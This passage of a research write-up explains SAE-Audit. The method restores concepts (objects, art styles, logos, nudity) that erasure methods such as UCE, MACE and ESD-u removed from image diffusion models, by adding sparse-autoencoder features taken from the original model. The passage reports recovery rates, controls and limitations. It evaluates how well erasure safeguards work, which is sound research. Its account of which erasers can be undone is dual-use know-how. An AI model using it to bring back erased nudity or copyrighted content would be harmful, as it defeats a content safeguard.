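$A$ measures how strongly and consistently the feature distinguishes the target from its counterpart in the original model. $R$ is the share of that difference that remains after the edit, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose two features both have $A = 3$, but the first keeps 10% of its difference and the second keeps 90%. The first scores 2.7 and the second scores 0.3, so SAE-Audit would choose the first.

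The main control adds the same amounts to randomly chosen features. A concept counts as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by a statistically significant margin of at least 20 percentage points. The final test uses different scenes from those used to choose the features and set the strength, so the features can't simply reproduce a picture they were chosen on.

Sixty-seven of the 78 combinations of eraser and target had enough usable cases. In about a fifth of all cases, the edited model still drew the target from an ordinary prompt.

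### What came back

Shi and colleagues tested each of the 67 combinations twice, using a different rule for choosing the blocks each time. They recovered the target in 22 combinations under one rule and 37 under the other. They recovered it under at least one rule in 40 combinations: 21 of 23 for objects, all 5 for nudity, 5 of 19 for styles, and 9 of 20 for characters and logos.

They also compared SAE-Audit with other ways of choosing what to add. One selects features by SAeUron's importance score and reverses the direction of the edit. Another uses no SAE and adds the average difference between the original model's activations on the two kinds of prompt. The table gives the average percentage of images in which the detector finds the target, with blocks chosen by the more successful rule.

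| What the researchers add | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit's features | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 |
| SAeUron's choice of features | 62 | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| Average difference, no SAE | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 |
| Random features | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A few dozen well-chosen features do much more than random ones, but Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had seen outcomes on the test scenes before making some of their choices. They then fixed the method in advance and generated new scenes for cats erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none for random features. The earlier rate for this combination was 76%, and the new result doesn't meet their own 20-point requirement.

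Human raters accepted a larger share of pictures than the detector did. In a sample for the same combination, three raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. The effect on cats is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell with an erased dog breed, 11 of 48 pictures counted as successes with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

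The detector can also count a concept as present when only fragments of it appear. Some pictures have cat fur but no cat, and some of the restored bicycles are repeated frames that replace the requested person. The scene is also preserved in 31 of the 40 recovered combinations, according to an automatic comparison with the erased model's pictures.

In another comparison, on cats erased with UCE, features chosen by SAeUron's score restored the cat in 21 of 48 pictures, while features chosen by SAE-Audit's own method restored it in 8. SAeUron's score uses only the original model, so at least in this case, restoring the concept didn't require knowing which features the eraser had weakened.

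### What a restored concept proves

When the edited model generates cats again, they may come from the information about cats that the researchers added from the original model, rather than from anything the edited model had kept. Shi and colleagues found that the added features can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The result shows that the edited model can still turn this information into a picture. This is expected for five of the six erasers, because they change only the cross-attention weights, which control how the prompt affects the image. Such an edit can stop the word "cat" from having its usual effect while leaving the layers that generate fur and whiskers untouched. The sixth eraser, ESD-u, changes the other weights, and its targets are harder to restore, with none recovered under one rule and five under the other.

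The adversarial results for nudity fit this account. UCE and MACE are among the erasure methods that fail most often under UnlearnDiffAtk, and SAE features restore nudity after either method has erased it.

A feature that stays active after erasure is also weak evidence. As a control, the group added features that still responded to the target after the edit. In almost every combination, these restored the target no better than the weakened features did. A surviving response shows that the edited model still processes the two prompts differently at that block, but the difference may have little effect on the final image.

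A weakened feature doesn't show exactly what the eraser removed, either. The original and erased models normally draw different pictures from the same prompt, so part of the difference in their features comes from the pictures. When Shi and colleagues tested the erasure of cats with UCE by giving both models the same half-finished image, they still saw weakened features, but the overlap with their original selection corresponds to only about eight of the 30 features.

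A failure to restore a concept with SAE features proves even less, because another method may still restore it. SAE features rarely brought back styles other than Seurat's, but adding the plain average difference restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner.

To measure how much of the cat concept an edited model has kept, researchers would need to add the same features to a model that certainly can't draw cats. Such a model is hard to make, because one trained from scratch without cat pictures would have different internal activations, and a direction taken from the original model would have no meaning there.

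The method has little use as an attack because it requires the original model, which can already draw the concept. It is more useful for comparing erasers, but Shi and colleagues haven't yet applied it to one that uses an SAE. PEAK would be a natural one to test because features added after the block it trains on would reach layers that still have their original weights.
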